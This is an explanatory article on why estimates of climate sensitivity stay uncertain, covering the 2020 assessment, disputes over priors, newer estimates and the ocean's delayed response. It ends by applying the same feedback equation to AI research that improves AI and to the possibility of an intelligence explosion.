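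Some errors shared between lines of evidence would cancel. If doubled carbon dioxide exerts a stronger forcing than scientists think, the estimate from recent warming is too high, because pollution offset part of the warming from carbon dioxide and the true net forcing was larger. The estimate from the ice age would be too low, because the ice sheets and the lower carbon dioxide both cooled the planet. The 2020 assessment ignored errors of this kind, which if anything makes its range too wide.

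The 2020 assessment found one serious candidate for an error that would push two lines of evidence the same way. If the uneven warming of the Pacific is a lasting response to greenhouse gases, then the low-cloud feedback is weaker than the process evidence indicates and the correction to the recent warming is too large, so both lines would overestimate sensitivity. To test the effect of such an error, the assessment approximated the two lines as bell curves for λ, 1.30 ± 0.44 and 1.07 ± 0.55, and assumed a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.21. The 5–95% range from these two lines alone widened from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The effect is small because the shared error is a minor part of each line's total error.

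This is reassuring only if the assumed standard deviation of 0.21 is about right. If the pattern never faded, the whole correction of 0.5 would be wrong. That error would be more than twice the standard deviation, and it would lower the estimate rather than just widen it. The table rows that omit a line of evidence offer some protection, since dropping either line also removes any error the two share. Without the evidence from recent warming, the 66 percent range is still 2.3 to 3.7°C. But that calculation includes the process estimate, which makes its own assumption about the Pacific.

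### The quarrel over priors

When evidence is strong enough, the prior hardly matters, so scientists seldom discuss it when they measure a length or a mass. The evidence on climate sensitivity is not that strong, and researchers have argued for years about which prior to use.

One option, which Sherwood and colleagues use for their main result, is to treat every value of each feedback as equally likely before considering any evidence. This initially allows for an unstable climate, with f above 1, which the length and stability of the geological record then rule out. But it also gives lower sensitivities more weight, so that one between 3 and 4°C starts out about nine times as likely as one between 10 and 11°C. Critics see this as dismissing high values in advance.

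The other option is a uniform prior, which expresses ignorance by treating every sensitivity up to some limit as equally likely. With a limit of 20°C, it assigns a 78 percent chance to values above 4.5°C before any data are considered. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, who later joined the 2020 assessment, criticized this practice in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011), which first appeared online in 2009. They were responding to a series of estimates that gave sensitivities above 6°C a chance of more than 5 percent. They called the uniform prior's properties unacceptable, according to the abstract reproduced by Curry (2011) in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. They found that with other assumptions the long fat tail "simply disappears", a phrase that the climate website Skeptical Science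 quotes. On this view, part of the tail in the published distributions came from the prior rather than from the climate or the data.

Many researchers have computed sensitivity by putting distributions for warming and forcing straight into a formula, without stating a prior. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, showed that many such results are equivalent to a Bayesian calculation with a hidden prior, sometimes an odd one. An example in the 2020 assessment shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Before the correction for the pattern effect, putting the figures for recent warming straight into the formula gives a median sensitivity of 3.1°C, while a uniform prior on sensitivity gives 4.3°C from the same figures.

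Sherwood and colleagues also object to the uniform prior on sensitivity because it requires assumptions about how the feedbacks combine. Sensitivity depends on the sum of the feedbacks. To make every sensitivity equally likely, their version had to give each feedback a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the others, as if the processes tended to compensate for one another. Learning that melting ice strongly amplifies warming would then be a reason to expect less amplification from clouds and the other feedbacks, even without new observations of them. They know of no physical reason to assume such compensation in advance.

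They ran the calculation anyway, and the last row of the table shows the result. The top of the 66 percent range rises from 3.9 to 4.5°C, nearly as far as it does when both past climates are left out. Sherwood and Forest conclude that agreement about priors would reduce the apparent uncertainty considerably. They suspect that the disagreement is partly about what a probability is. Some researchers take it to be what a person really expects and would bet on, while others take it to be the output of a calculation from stated assumptions, which should look as neutral as possible. Sherwood and Forest favour the first meaning because they consider it more useful for decisions.

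The choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. The two priors' 95th-percentile estimates of climate sensitivity differ by 1.7°C without the process evidence and by 1.0°C with all the evidence.

### The IPCC's range and Roe and Baker's forecast

In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range (at least 66 percent) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least 90 percent) of 2 to 5°C. Sherwood and Forest say that the panel approximately adopted the 2020 result. The panel's ranges are slightly wider than those of the 2020 assessment's main calculation and narrower than its cautious bounds.

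The likely range was 2.5°C wide in 2007, when Roe and Baker forecast that it would change little. By 2021 it was 1.5°C wide, half a degree narrower at each end. Their forecast covered only the 2013 report, but they based it on the general argument that better knowledge of the physical processes would narrow the range very little.

On that narrower point, the 2020 assessment supports Roe and Baker surprisingly well. Its process evidence alone gives a 66 percent range of 2.3 to 4.6°C for climate sensitivity. This corresponds to a feedback factor of about 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the same spread Roe and Baker used 13 years earlier. The comparison slightly understates the progress made in between, because the 2020 figure allows for errors that a spread among models leaves out.

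Adding the other lines of evidence lowered the standard deviation to about 0.08, almost as much as combining three equally good, independent estimates would have. Putting a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.08 into Roe and Baker's formula reproduces the assessment's main ranges to within about 0.1°C, along with its 7 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The distribution is still skewed towards high values, as Roe and Baker said it would be, but it is much narrower than theirs.

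## Has the range narrowed further since 2020?

The range has not narrowed much, and the newer estimates disagree about where it lies. Since 2020, researchers have published central values for climate sensitivity from 2.2 to 4.9°C. Some of their ranges are narrower than the 2020 assessment's, but one team estimated the cloud feedback more precisely and got a wider range. That result is the clearest recent test of how feedbacks affect uncertainty.

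### A better cloud estimate and a wider range

Wilson Kemsley and colleagues repeated the 2020 assessment's calculation and changed only the figure for clouds. Their satellite-based estimate is higher than the assessment's and has a smaller error. As a control, they also repeated the calculation with their higher central value and the assessment's larger error.

| Cloud feedback used (watts per square metre per degree, with 90% range) | Median sensitivity | 90% range | Width of the range |
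|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 ± 0.54 (2020 assessment) | 3.11°C | 2.26 to 4.70°C | 2.44°C |
| 0.64 ± 0.54 (control) | 3.30°C | 2.36 to 5.05°C | 2.69°C |
| 0.64 ± 0.32 (new estimate) | 3.35°C | 2.46 to 4.98°C | 2.52°C |

The control separates the two changes. Raising the central value widened the range by 0.25°C, and reducing the error then narrowed it by 0.17°C, so overall the range grew by 0.08°C.

The control range is wider than the original because errors grow with the square of the sensitivity. The square of 3.30 is 13 percent larger than the square of 3.11, and the control range is 10 percent wider.

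The smaller cloud error narrowed the range only modestly because clouds are one of several feedbacks, and the feedbacks are one of several lines of evidence. Cutting the cloud error by two fifths lowers the standard deviation of λ, as estimated from all the feedback processes, from 0.44 to about 0.35. When evidence from recent warming and past climates is included, the range is only 6 percent narrower than in the control.

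Hannart and his colleagues were therefore right that a smaller error narrows the range if the central value stays the same. Roe and Baker were also right to be pessimistic about the practical result in this case, but because the new estimate moved the central value towards values where feedbacks amplify errors more, not for the reason they gave.

Wilson Kemsley's team also tried two methods that start from climate models. In the first, they fitted a line relating sensitivity to cloud feedback across 16 models, which gave a sensitivity of 4.92 ± 1.50°C at the observed feedback. In the second, they fitted a joint bell curve to the models' sensitivities and their feedbacks from high and low clouds, which gave 4.63 ± 1.46°C. Both ranges are narrower than the models' own spread of ±1.74°C. But both methods assume that sensitivity rises linearly with the feedback, so a higher feedback cannot widen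 the range.

The results also depend on which models are included. The 16 models have a high average sensitivity of 4.06°C. A version of the second method gives 3.70 ± 1.48°C when applied to 46 models, which average 3.48°C. Sherwood and Forest object to treating any collection of models as a probability distribution, because the models share simplifications and mistakes. The 3.35°C figure is more credible because it also has to fit evidence from recent warming and past climates.

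### Were past climates more sensitive than today's?

In 2020, the strongest evidence against high sensitivity came from past climates, but newer reconstructions seemed to weaken it. The assessment took the Pliocene to be about 3°C warmer than pre-industrial times and the last ice age to be about 5°C colder. Recent reconstructions suggest about 4°C and 6°C. If similar changes in carbon dioxide accompanied larger temperature changes, the climate would seem more sensitive. The warmer Pliocene implied a sensitivity of 4.8°C. In 2023, Hansen and colleagues obtained the same figure, plus or minus 1.2°C, largely from the ice age.

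In 2026, Cooper, Armour and colleagues applied the pattern effect to the distant past in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, and drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of reconstruction. These reconstructions are maps that researchers make by adjusting climate simulations towards physical traces of past temperatures. All the Pliocene maps show more warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic than models predict from carbon dioxide alone. When these seas warm more than the stormy parts of the tropics, the lower atmosphere becomes less stable and low cloud declines.

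To measure this effect, they ran five atmosphere models with sea temperatures and sea ice for pre-industrial times, for doubled carbon dioxide, and for several versions of the Pliocene. They kept everything else the same, so dividing the change in the energy balance by the change in temperature gave λ for each pattern of warming. All five models had a smaller λ with the Pliocene pattern, by an average of 0.37 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

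In the Pliocene, greenhouse gases supplied about 2.2 watts per square metre of forcing, and smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and different coastlines added about 1.7. Dividing the total of 3.9 by a warming of 4.1°C gives a λ of roughly 1.0 and a sensitivity of about 4.0°C. Adding the correction of 0.37 gives the λ for carbon dioxide alone, about 1.4, and lowers the sensitivity to about 2.9°C. In the full calculation for the Pliocene, the correction lowers the best fit from 3.7 to 2.7°C.

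Cooper and his colleagues made a similar correction for the ice age, when the North American ice sheets amplified the cooling of the oceans outside the tropics. After adding the assessment's other evidence, they got a median of 2.8°C and a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. When they started by assuming that every sensitivity was equally likely, the range was 2.3 to 4.6°C, compared with 2.4 to 5.7°C under the same starting assumption in 2020. For a moderate emissions scenario, the correction lowers the expected warming by the end of this century from 2.7 to 2.5°C.

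Cooper and colleagues concede that the size of the correction is uncertain, partly because they have little evidence from the Southern Ocean, where the extra warming matters most. They also can't say exactly how much of that warming came from changes in ice and land and how much was a slow response to carbon dioxide. In long simulations, the Southern Ocean keeps warming for thousands of years after carbon dioxide rises. If carbon dioxide eventually produces part of the Pliocene pattern by itself, the correction removes too much. They note that the ice-age maps show no matching extra cooling in the Southern Ocean, which suggests that carbon dioxide was not the main cause. The Pliocene forcing is also uncertain.

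The two corrections also share atmosphere models and parts of the reconstruction method, so the same error could affect both. Cooper and his colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.56 and found that ignoring it changed their limits by less than 0.1°C. That test would miss errors common to all five models, and in the 2020 assessment the two past climates together limited the upper end of the range.

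Their estimate is for a world that keeps its present ice sheets. They warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could change the pattern of ocean warming and set off feedbacks like those of the Pliocene.

### The dispute over a much lower estimate

Lewis, an independent researcher, reworked the 2020 assessment two years after it appeared. He kept its basic equations, changed the statistics and many of the inputs, and obtained a median of 2.16°C, the lowest of the recent estimates. In *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, Lewis (2025) defends this estimate against criticism from Sherwood and Forest and shows how it fell as he added each group of changes.

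| Changes, added in order | Median | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020 assessment) | 3.1°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Corrected statistics and a different prior | 3.23°C | 2.3 to 5.05°C |
| Treatment of the forcing from CO₂, and the ratio of equilibrium warming to S | 2.82°C | 1.95 to 4.35°C |
| Newer figures for recent warming and for forcing other than pollution | 2.64°C | 1.85 to 4.1°C |
| Ice age | 2.48°C | 1.7 to 3.9°C |
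| Pliocene | 2.36°C | 1.65 to 3.65°C |
| Feedback processes, mainly clouds | 2.19°C | 1.55 to 3.3°C |
| Pattern effect and pollution in the recent record | 2.16°C | 1.55 to 3.2°C |

The changes in the last row lower the median by only 0.03°C, so they explain little of the low result. Sherwood and Forest had blamed that result on selective use of evidence, above all on these changes, which they said had allowed Lewis to conclude that recent warming rules out a high sensitivity. But Lewis's range from recent warming alone is 1.2 to 7.6°C, which rules out very little at the upper end.

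They also described the errors that Lewis claimed to have found as differences of opinion with little effect on the outcome. That is fair for his statistical changes, which raised his estimate slightly, but not for the change in the next row, which lowers the median by 0.41°C. That change concerns the straight line that modellers fit to 150 simulated years to find S. The line's slope gives λ, and its value at zero warming gives an estimate of the forcing. This estimate is too low in most models because feedbacks change during the first decades, which makes the true path curved. But calculating S from the slope requires that same estimate. The assessment instead divided a larger, more realistic forcing by the slope, which Lewis calculates made S about 16 percent too high for two of its lines of evidence. His point is arithmetically sound, although the size of the adjustment comes from climate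 models.

Sherwood and Forest's broader criticism is about structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a study's equations and assumptions are right, rather than error in its input numbers. Researchers often choose one plausible approach, ignore the others, and publish a range that reflects only the errors within that approach. Sherwood and Forest think every recent probabilistic study they reviewed has this fault, including Lewis's. As a result of such choices, different teams have derived barely overlapping distributions from essentially the same evidence. Sherwood and Forest would average over the reasonable alternatives.

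Lewis replies that he kept every structural uncertainty the assessment had included, and that almost all the error estimates for his inputs were at least as large as the assessment's. He adds that doubt about whether the eastern Pacific will eventually warm as models predict, which may be the most important structural uncertainty, points towards lower sensitivity.

This answers the charge that he was less careful than the assessment, but not the case for averaging. Nearly every change he made to the inputs lowered his estimate, and other researchers have since made some of the same choices differently. He reduced the cloud feedback from 0.45 to 0.27, which is below the 90 percent range that Wilson Kemsley's group later reported. He also assumed a milder ice age than the assessment did, while Cooper's group assumed a colder one. But he kept an adjustment that raises the ice-age estimate, and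 Cooper's correction for the pattern of cooling lowers it. No single disputed choice explains his result. Restoring the assessment's cloud feedback, for example, raises his median only to 2.28°C.

The two sides also disagree about what a probability range should represent. Sherwood and Forest think it should express what people would bet on. Lewis rejects that view and wants a method whose 90 percent ranges would contain the true value about 90 percent of the time over many uses. He therefore computes the prior from how informative the data are at each value of climate sensitivity. He objects that using experts' expectations instead counts some evidence twice, because the experts formed those expectations from the same observations.

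### How conflicting evidence can look precise

Marvel and Webb, who helped write the 2020 assessment, trace such disagreements in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025) to three choices every analyst must make: which evidence to accept, which equations relate it to sensitivity, and which priors to assume. They partly agree with Lewis about one input, the assessment's correction for the pattern effect in recent warming. They say the correction may be too large, and its stated uncertainty too small, because it relied on the sea temperature record that produces the largest effect.

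Estimates of sensitivity from the ice age depend on which figures for cooling and forcing are used. The simplest equation gives a 90 percent range of 1.2 to 3.7°C with the assessment's figures, and 2.6 to 4.7°C with those from Tierney and colleagues, who published a new temperature reconstruction in the same year. The assessment allowed for 3 to 7°C of cooling, while Tierney's group estimated 5.7 to 6.5°C.

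Pooling many studies can make the problem worse. Marvel and Webb combined the published estimates of ice-age cooling in two ways. If the studies all measure the same quantity and differ only through their stated errors, the cooling was between 4.5 and 4.8°C. If they can also differ because of their methods, it was between 4.8 and 5.9°C. The first range is much narrower only because of its assumption about errors, which is hard to believe given how scattered the results are.

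A related problem is that multiplying likelihoods can hide disagreement between lines of evidence. Marvel and Webb call this the Twin Peaks problem. Suppose one line of evidence gives a λ of 1.0 and another gives 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Multiplying the two bell curves gives 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.21, exactly as if both had given 1.5. With likelihoods of other shapes, the combined range can even narrow as the disagreement grows. The disagreement may mean that the two lines measure different things, for example because feedbacks were weaker in a cold climate.

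One can test this by comparing how well different equations explain all the evidence. Equations that let feedbacks vary with temperature do better by a factor of 1.33 with the assessment's ice-age figures, but the simpler equations do slightly better with Tierney's. Neither result is close to decisive, so the analyst's prior opinion still matters.

Marvel and Webb make three recommendations for future assessments. The first is to pool published studies with a method that allows for differences between them beyond their stated errors. The second is for the organisers to fix the equations beforehand, or to list several candidates and weight each by how well it fits. Lewis's argument about forcing would become a choice between stated alternatives, and the final range would cover both unless the evidence favoured one. The third is to collect experts' opinions as priors and give them equal weight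 at the start. Experts who are very confident in a value that the evidence contradicts would automatically lose influence.

### Is the feedback factor better known?

The width of a range in degrees is a poor measure of how much researchers have learned about feedbacks. The table below converts the limits of each 90 percent range into feedback factors, using f = 1 − 1.2/T.

| Estimate | Median | 90% range | Width | Matching values of f | Width in f |
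|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 assessment | 3.1°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C | 2.4°C | 0.47 to 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Lewis, 2022 version | 2.2°C | 1.55 to 3.2°C | 1.65°C | 0.23 to 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues | 3.35°C | 2.5 to 5.0°C | 2.5°C | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 2.8°C | 2.1 to 4.0°C | 1.9°C | 0.43 to 0.70 | 0.27 |

Lewis's range is the narrowest in degrees but the widest in f, and would still be the widest in f, at about 0.35, with his lower forcing. Cooper's range is a fifth narrower than the assessment's in degrees but practically the same in f. Both ranges shrank mainly because their central estimates fell, which reduced the amplification of errors. Only Wilson Kemsley's group clearly reduced the uncertainty in f, and its range is the widest in degrees.

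Lewis's range ends at 3.2°C, below the median that Wilson Kemsley's group obtained from the same basic framework. At least one of the two distributions must therefore be a poor guide to the true value, even though each team allowed for the errors it knew about.

Wilson Kemsley and her colleagues kept the 2020 assessment's evidence on past climates, and Cooper and his colleagues kept its estimate of cloud feedback, so neither result includes the other's revision. A rough calculation that combines both revisions, treating each line of evidence as a bell curve for λ, gives a median of about 3.1°C and a 90 percent range of about 2.3 to 4.4°C. The higher cloud feedback and the lower estimate from past climates nearly cancel, so the median returns to its 2020 value and the range is only slightly narrower.

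Sherwood and Forest judged in 2024 that the assessment's distribution was still approximately valid, and they expect further narrowing to be slow. They think the most promising approaches are applying machine learning to satellite records of clouds, explaining the uneven warming of the Pacific, and learning more about past forcings such as smoke from fires. They expect almost nothing from more accurate measurements of how much the world has warmed or of its present energy imbalance, because scientists already know both quantities well but not how to infer climate sensitivity from them.

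## Why does early warming reveal so little about the final warming?

Early warming reveals little because feedbacks act only on warming that has already happened. Just after a forcing begins, there is hardly any warming to amplify, so a sensitive planet and an insensitive one warm at nearly the same rate. Their temperatures diverge later, and the sensitive planet takes much longer to approach its final temperature. Estimating climate sensitivity from the temperature record therefore involves a long delay, as well as the lopsided errors that come from dividing by 1 − f.

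### A planet with one store of heat

The simplest model that includes time treats the air, the land and the upper ocean as a single box with one temperature. Its heat capacity, C, is the energy it takes to warm the box by one degree. Energy that the planet absorbs and does not radiate away warms the box:

C × rate of warming = F − λT

Here F is the forcing and T is the warming so far. At the start T is zero, so the box warms at a rate of F/C whatever the value of λ. *Climate Sensitivity to Increasing Greenhouse Gases*, by Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, likewise states that the direct forcing alone sets the rate at which the ocean first warms. As T rises, the planet sheds more energy, and the warming stops when λT equals F.

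If the forcing is constant, the warming still to come shrinks by the same proportion every year, which gives

T = (F/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt/C))

where t is the time since the forcing began. The quantity C/λ is the response time, after which the planet has completed 63 percent of its final warming. Roe considers the formula for the response time "arguably one of the most important equations in climate dynamics". Since λ is 3.33 × (1 − f), positive feedbacks lengthen the response time by the same factor as they increase the final warming.

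For times much shorter than the response time, the solution is approximately

T ≈ (F/C) × t − (λF/2C²) × t²

The first term does not contain λ. The second does, but it starts out very small because it grows with the square of time.

If both planets have a forcing of 4 watts per square metre and a heat capacity of 14 watt-years per square metre per degree, roughly that of the top 110 metres of the sea, they start to warm at 0.29°C per year. The planet with an f of 0.65 eventually warms by 3.4°C, with a response time of 12 years. The planet with an f of 0.85 eventually warms by 8.0°C, with a response time of 28 years, 2.3 times as long. After one year, their temperatures differ by less than 0.01°C.

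### Why the deep ocean makes the delay longer

The one-box model warms too quickly, because in reality heat also passes from the upper ocean into the water below. If it spreads by diffusion, it reaches a depth that grows as the square root of time, so the amount of water taking part in the warming grows in the same way. Putting √t in place of C in the formula for the response time gives

t ∝ √t/λ, and therefore t ∝ 1/λ²

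The response time is proportional to 1/λ² and climate sensitivity to 1/λ, so the response time grows as the square of the sensitivity. Raising the feedback factor f from 0.65 to 0.85 makes the response time 5.4 times as long. A more sensitive planet keeps warming for longer, so heat has time to reach deeper water, which must then warm too.

The real ocean has a well-mixed upper layer, so the rule is only approximate. In 1984, Hansen and his colleagues modelled the ocean as a mixed layer 110 metres deep with diffusion below it. They estimated the diffusion rate from the spread of radioactive tritium left by nuclear weapons tests. They calculated response times of 27 years for a sensitivity of 2°C, 55 years for 3°C and about 100 years for 4.2°C, so the time increases almost fourfold while the sensitivity roughly doubles. When they let mixing vary from place to place, they found response times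 of 20 to 50 years at low latitudes and 200 to 400 years at high latitudes.

The table shows how the two planets warm after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. The last two columns include a deep ocean with the diffusion rate that Hansen's group used.

| Years after the doubling | One box, f = 0.65 | One box, f = 0.85 | With deep ocean, f = 0.65 | With deep ocean, f = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
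| 1 | 0.3°C | 0.3°C | 0.2°C | 0.2°C |
| 10 | 1.9°C | 2.4°C | 1.0°C | 1.1°C |
| 50 | 3.4°C | 6.7°C | 1.9°C | 2.6°C |
| 100 | 3.4°C | 7.8°C | 2.3°C | 3.5°C |
| 500 | 3.4°C | 8.0°C | 2.9°C | 5.4°C |
| 1,000 | 3.4°C | 8.0°C | 3.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Eventually | 3.4°C | 8.0°C | 3.4°C | 8.0°C |

With a deep ocean, the less sensitive planet takes about 77 years to complete 63 percent of its warming, and the more sensitive one takes about 370. Their temperatures differ by only 0.1°C after ten years and 0.7°C after fifty, although they will eventually differ by 4.6°C. After a thousand years, the more sensitive planet still has about 2°C of warming to come.

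Natural temperature fluctuations make such small early differences harder to detect, and these fluctuations are larger on a more sensitive planet. Roe shows that if random disturbances drive the one-box model, the variance of temperature is proportional to 1/(1 − f), because a planet that sheds energy slowly also recovers slowly from each disturbance. With the same disturbances, the typical fluctuation would be about 1.5 times as large at an f of 0.85 as at 0.65. The size of the fluctuations is in principle another clue to sensitivity, but larger fluctuations also obscure the warming trend.

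### The tail arrives last

Baker and Roe worked out what this means for the distribution of warming in *The shape of things to come: why is climate change so predictable?* (2009). Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman used almost the same model to study the economic consequences in *Climate sensitivity: should the climate tail wag the policy dog?* (2013). The model has a mixed layer above a deep ocean in which heat diffuses downwards while cold water wells up. Roe and Bauman gave f the familiar mean of 0.65 and standard deviation of 0.13, and cut off values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

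After a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, the distribution of warming starts out symmetric and becomes skewed only gradually. This is because the approximation for early warming contains λ only as a multiplier, so a symmetric error in f produces a symmetric error in the warming. The division by λ, which creates the long upper tail, takes full effect only as the planet nears equilibrium. Planets with low sensitivity settle within decades or a century, while those in the tail take thousands of years. Even in the most extreme case in Roe and Bauman's calculation, where f is 1.04 and there is no equilibrium, warming by 6°C takes about 250 years.

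By the strict definition, the tail is not fat at any finite date. When f is 1, the planet sheds none of the extra energy, but it can warm only as fast as that energy accumulates. With the ocean assumed in the table, it would be about 5°C warmer after a century and 18.5°C warmer after a thousand years, even though the formula for the final warming gives infinity.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if damage rises steeply enough with temperature, a small chance of catastrophic warming can dominate the expected cost of climate change. His argument depends on how slowly the probability falls at higher levels of warming. Because the hottest outcomes are centuries away, the argument is weaker in any calculation that gives less weight to later damage.

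Roe and Bauman tested this with one of Weitzman's damage functions, in which warming of 6°C halves consumption and warming of 12°C destroys 99 percent of it. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, they found that people today should give up less than 1 percent of their consumption to avoid the damage. That figure depends as much on economics as on physics, because Roe and Bauman assumed growth of 2 percent a year, which makes people 141 times richer after 250 years. In the most extreme case, warming would reduce this to 66 times, so the people harmed would still be far richer than the people paying to protect them. Someone who doubts that growth will last that long, or that it would survive 6°C of warming, has little reason to accept the figure.

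Dangerous warming can still come quickly, even if the most extreme warming arrives slowly. Roe and Bauman ran a second scenario with unrestrained emissions, in which the forcing reaches about 8 watts per square metre by 2100. The median warming by that date was 4°C, with a range of about 3 to 8°C, and in that case people should give up about 40 percent of their consumption to avoid the damage. The distribution was not especially skewed, and the danger came mostly from the strong forcing and the assumed damage rather than the extreme tail of climate sensitivity. Roe and Armour had already argued that concern about the tail was partly misplaced, because climate change threatens serious harm this century whatever the exact shape of the distribution.

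These results assume that the ocean keeps absorbing heat as it does now. Hansen's group pointed out in 1984 that a warmer, fresher surface layer might mix less with the water below. If mixing nearly stopped, the surface could approach its final temperature in 10 to 20 years. They thought changes in the regions where deep water forms could be important, but had too little information to calculate them.

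### Why slow warming can also be dangerous

The delay in warming also delays the evidence of how much damage is coming. Fifty years after the doubling in the table, the planet with an f of 0.65 has had more than half of its eventual warming, while the planet with an f of 0.85 has had only a third. People on the second planet would have seen 2.6°C of warming, with another 5.4°C to come. If they waited to learn their planet's sensitivity from the temperature record, they would find out after most of the relevant emissions had occurred.

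Hansen, Russell and colleagues (1985) concluded in *Climate Response Times* that if climate sensitivity was 3°C or more, most of the warming from the gases already added to the air had probably not yet occurred. They argued that this called a policy of "wait and see" into question. In 1984 they had calculated, using a sensitivity of 4.2°C, that almost 1°C of warming was still to come even if concentrations stopped rising at once.

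That commitment assumes that concentrations stay constant. If emissions stopped, the oceans and plants would keep absorbing some of the carbon dioxide, the forcing would fall, and much of the remaining warming might never happen. Later generations can therefore avoid the full equilibrium warming, but only if emissions fall almost to zero. If the climate is highly sensitive, they have less room for delay, even though they get less early evidence of that sensitivity.

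### Why the same warming can fit two sensitivities

Scientists can also measure how much heat the ocean is absorbing. Fifty years after the doubling, the two planets with deep oceans have warmed by 1.9 and 2.6°C, and their energy imbalances are 1.7 and 2.7 watts per square metre. Subtracting the imbalance from the forcing of 4 and dividing by the warming gives a λ of about 1.2 for the first planet and 0.5 for the second. If scientists knew the forcing exactly, they could calculate the final warming this way without waiting for equilibrium.

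The actual forcing is uncertain, mainly because it is unclear how much pollution particles, or aerosols, cool the planet. The two cases below both use the 2020 assessment's figures of 1.03°C of observed warming and a 0.6 watts per square metre increase in the energy imbalance. Their net forcings are well inside the assessment's range. Both cases assume that greenhouse gases alone exert 3 watts per square metre, and both leave out the pattern effect.

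| | Weak aerosol cooling | Strong aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing from aerosols | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Net forcing | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Implied λ | 1.75 | 0.58 |
| Implied climate sensitivity | 2.3°C | 6.9°C |
| Eventual warming if the aerosols disappear and greenhouse gases stay constant | 1.7°C | 5.2°C |

Both columns match the same observed warming and heat uptake. Later warming is greater in the second case because cleaner air exposes more hidden warming and the planet responds more strongly.

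Economic models that ignore this pairing of high sensitivity with weak past forcing assume the same present forcing at every sensitivity, so their high-sensitivity cases warm too soon. In Roe and Bauman's scenario with unrestrained emissions, ignoring both the pairing and the heat still flowing into the ocean moved a 20 percent loss of consumption in the most extreme case from 2080 to 2050. It also doubled the share of consumption worth giving up, from 40 to 80 percent.

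*Analytical solution for the effect of increasing CO2 on global mean temperature* (Wigley and Schlesinger, 1985) showed that the previous century of warming was compatible with a wide range of sensitivities. In 1984, Hansen's group had estimated that warming of 0.5°C since 1850 implied a sensitivity of 2.5 to 5°C, or 2 to 7°C allowing for an error of 0.1°C in the warming. Hansen's group also criticised a 1983 assessment for assuming a response time of 15 years whatever the sensitivity, which biased its estimate downwards because a sensitive planet would have completed less of its warming than the calculation assumed.

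The ambiguity should shrink as greenhouse gases accumulate and the air becomes cleaner, because aerosols will account for a smaller share of the total forcing and the same error in their effect will matter less. In *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014) estimated how long this would take. They used an energy balance model to simulate worlds with known sensitivities, and calculated when observations of temperature and ocean heat could distinguish between them. By 2030 the observations could tell a sensitivity of 1.5°C apart from one of 3°C. Separating 3°C from 4.5°C took until 2040, and separating 4.5°C from 6°C took until 2065, so people learned most slowly about the high sensitivities, which would do the most harm. The 2020 assessment could practically rule out 1.5°C ten years earlier than this because it also used evidence that did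 not depend on waiting for the ocean to warm.

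## Does progress in AI capability feed on itself in the same way?

The equation for warming also describes AI research if AI helps improve AI. The feedback factor of this loop is probably below 1 today, but it is rising as AI takes over more of the research, and the evidence does not rule out values above 1.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast this as the question of how large a further gain a system gets when it reinvests a gain in cognitive ability.

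Good was too confident when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that even AI that could do all the research would not necessarily cause one, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names Chollet among the critics who think that diminishing returns or other basic constraints would prevent an explosion.

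### The loop as an equation

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.2 and cumulative research input doubles every year, software efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year.

Some of that improvement comes back as research. The automated share, s, is the fraction of an improvement in AI software that returns as additional research input. Let software efficiency grow at a rate g, and let the input that laboratories add from outside the loop, in people and computers, grow at a rate n. Total research input then grows at n + s·g, so

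g = r × (n + s·g)

and solving for g gives

g = r·n/(1 − r·s)

This has the same form as T = 1.2 + fT. The growth rate g corresponds to the warming T, and r·n, the growth that would occur if AI did no research, corresponds to the 1.2°C that carbon dioxide causes by itself. The feedback factor is r·s, so the gain is 1/(1 − r·s). The table uses an r of 1.2 and assumes that laboratories double their outside input every year.

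| Automated share s | Feedback factor r·s | Gain | Doublings of software efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 | 30 |
| above 0.83 | above 1 | none | no steady rate |

Below the threshold, progress still depends on n, so it slows down if laboratories stop adding people and computers, however large the gain. Above the threshold, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even if n is zero. Economists have concentrated on whether AI will cross this threshold. The climate formula draws attention to the region just below it, where growth is finite but extremely sensitive to small changes in r or s.

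Errors in r are amplified by the square of the gain, as errors in f are for the climate. If s is 0.5 and the best estimate of r is 1.2, give or take 0.4, software efficiency doubles 3.0 times a year at the central value, 1.3 times when r is 0.8 and 8.0 times when r is 1.6. Lowering r by 0.4 therefore removes 1.7 doublings a year, while raising it by the same amount adds 5.0.

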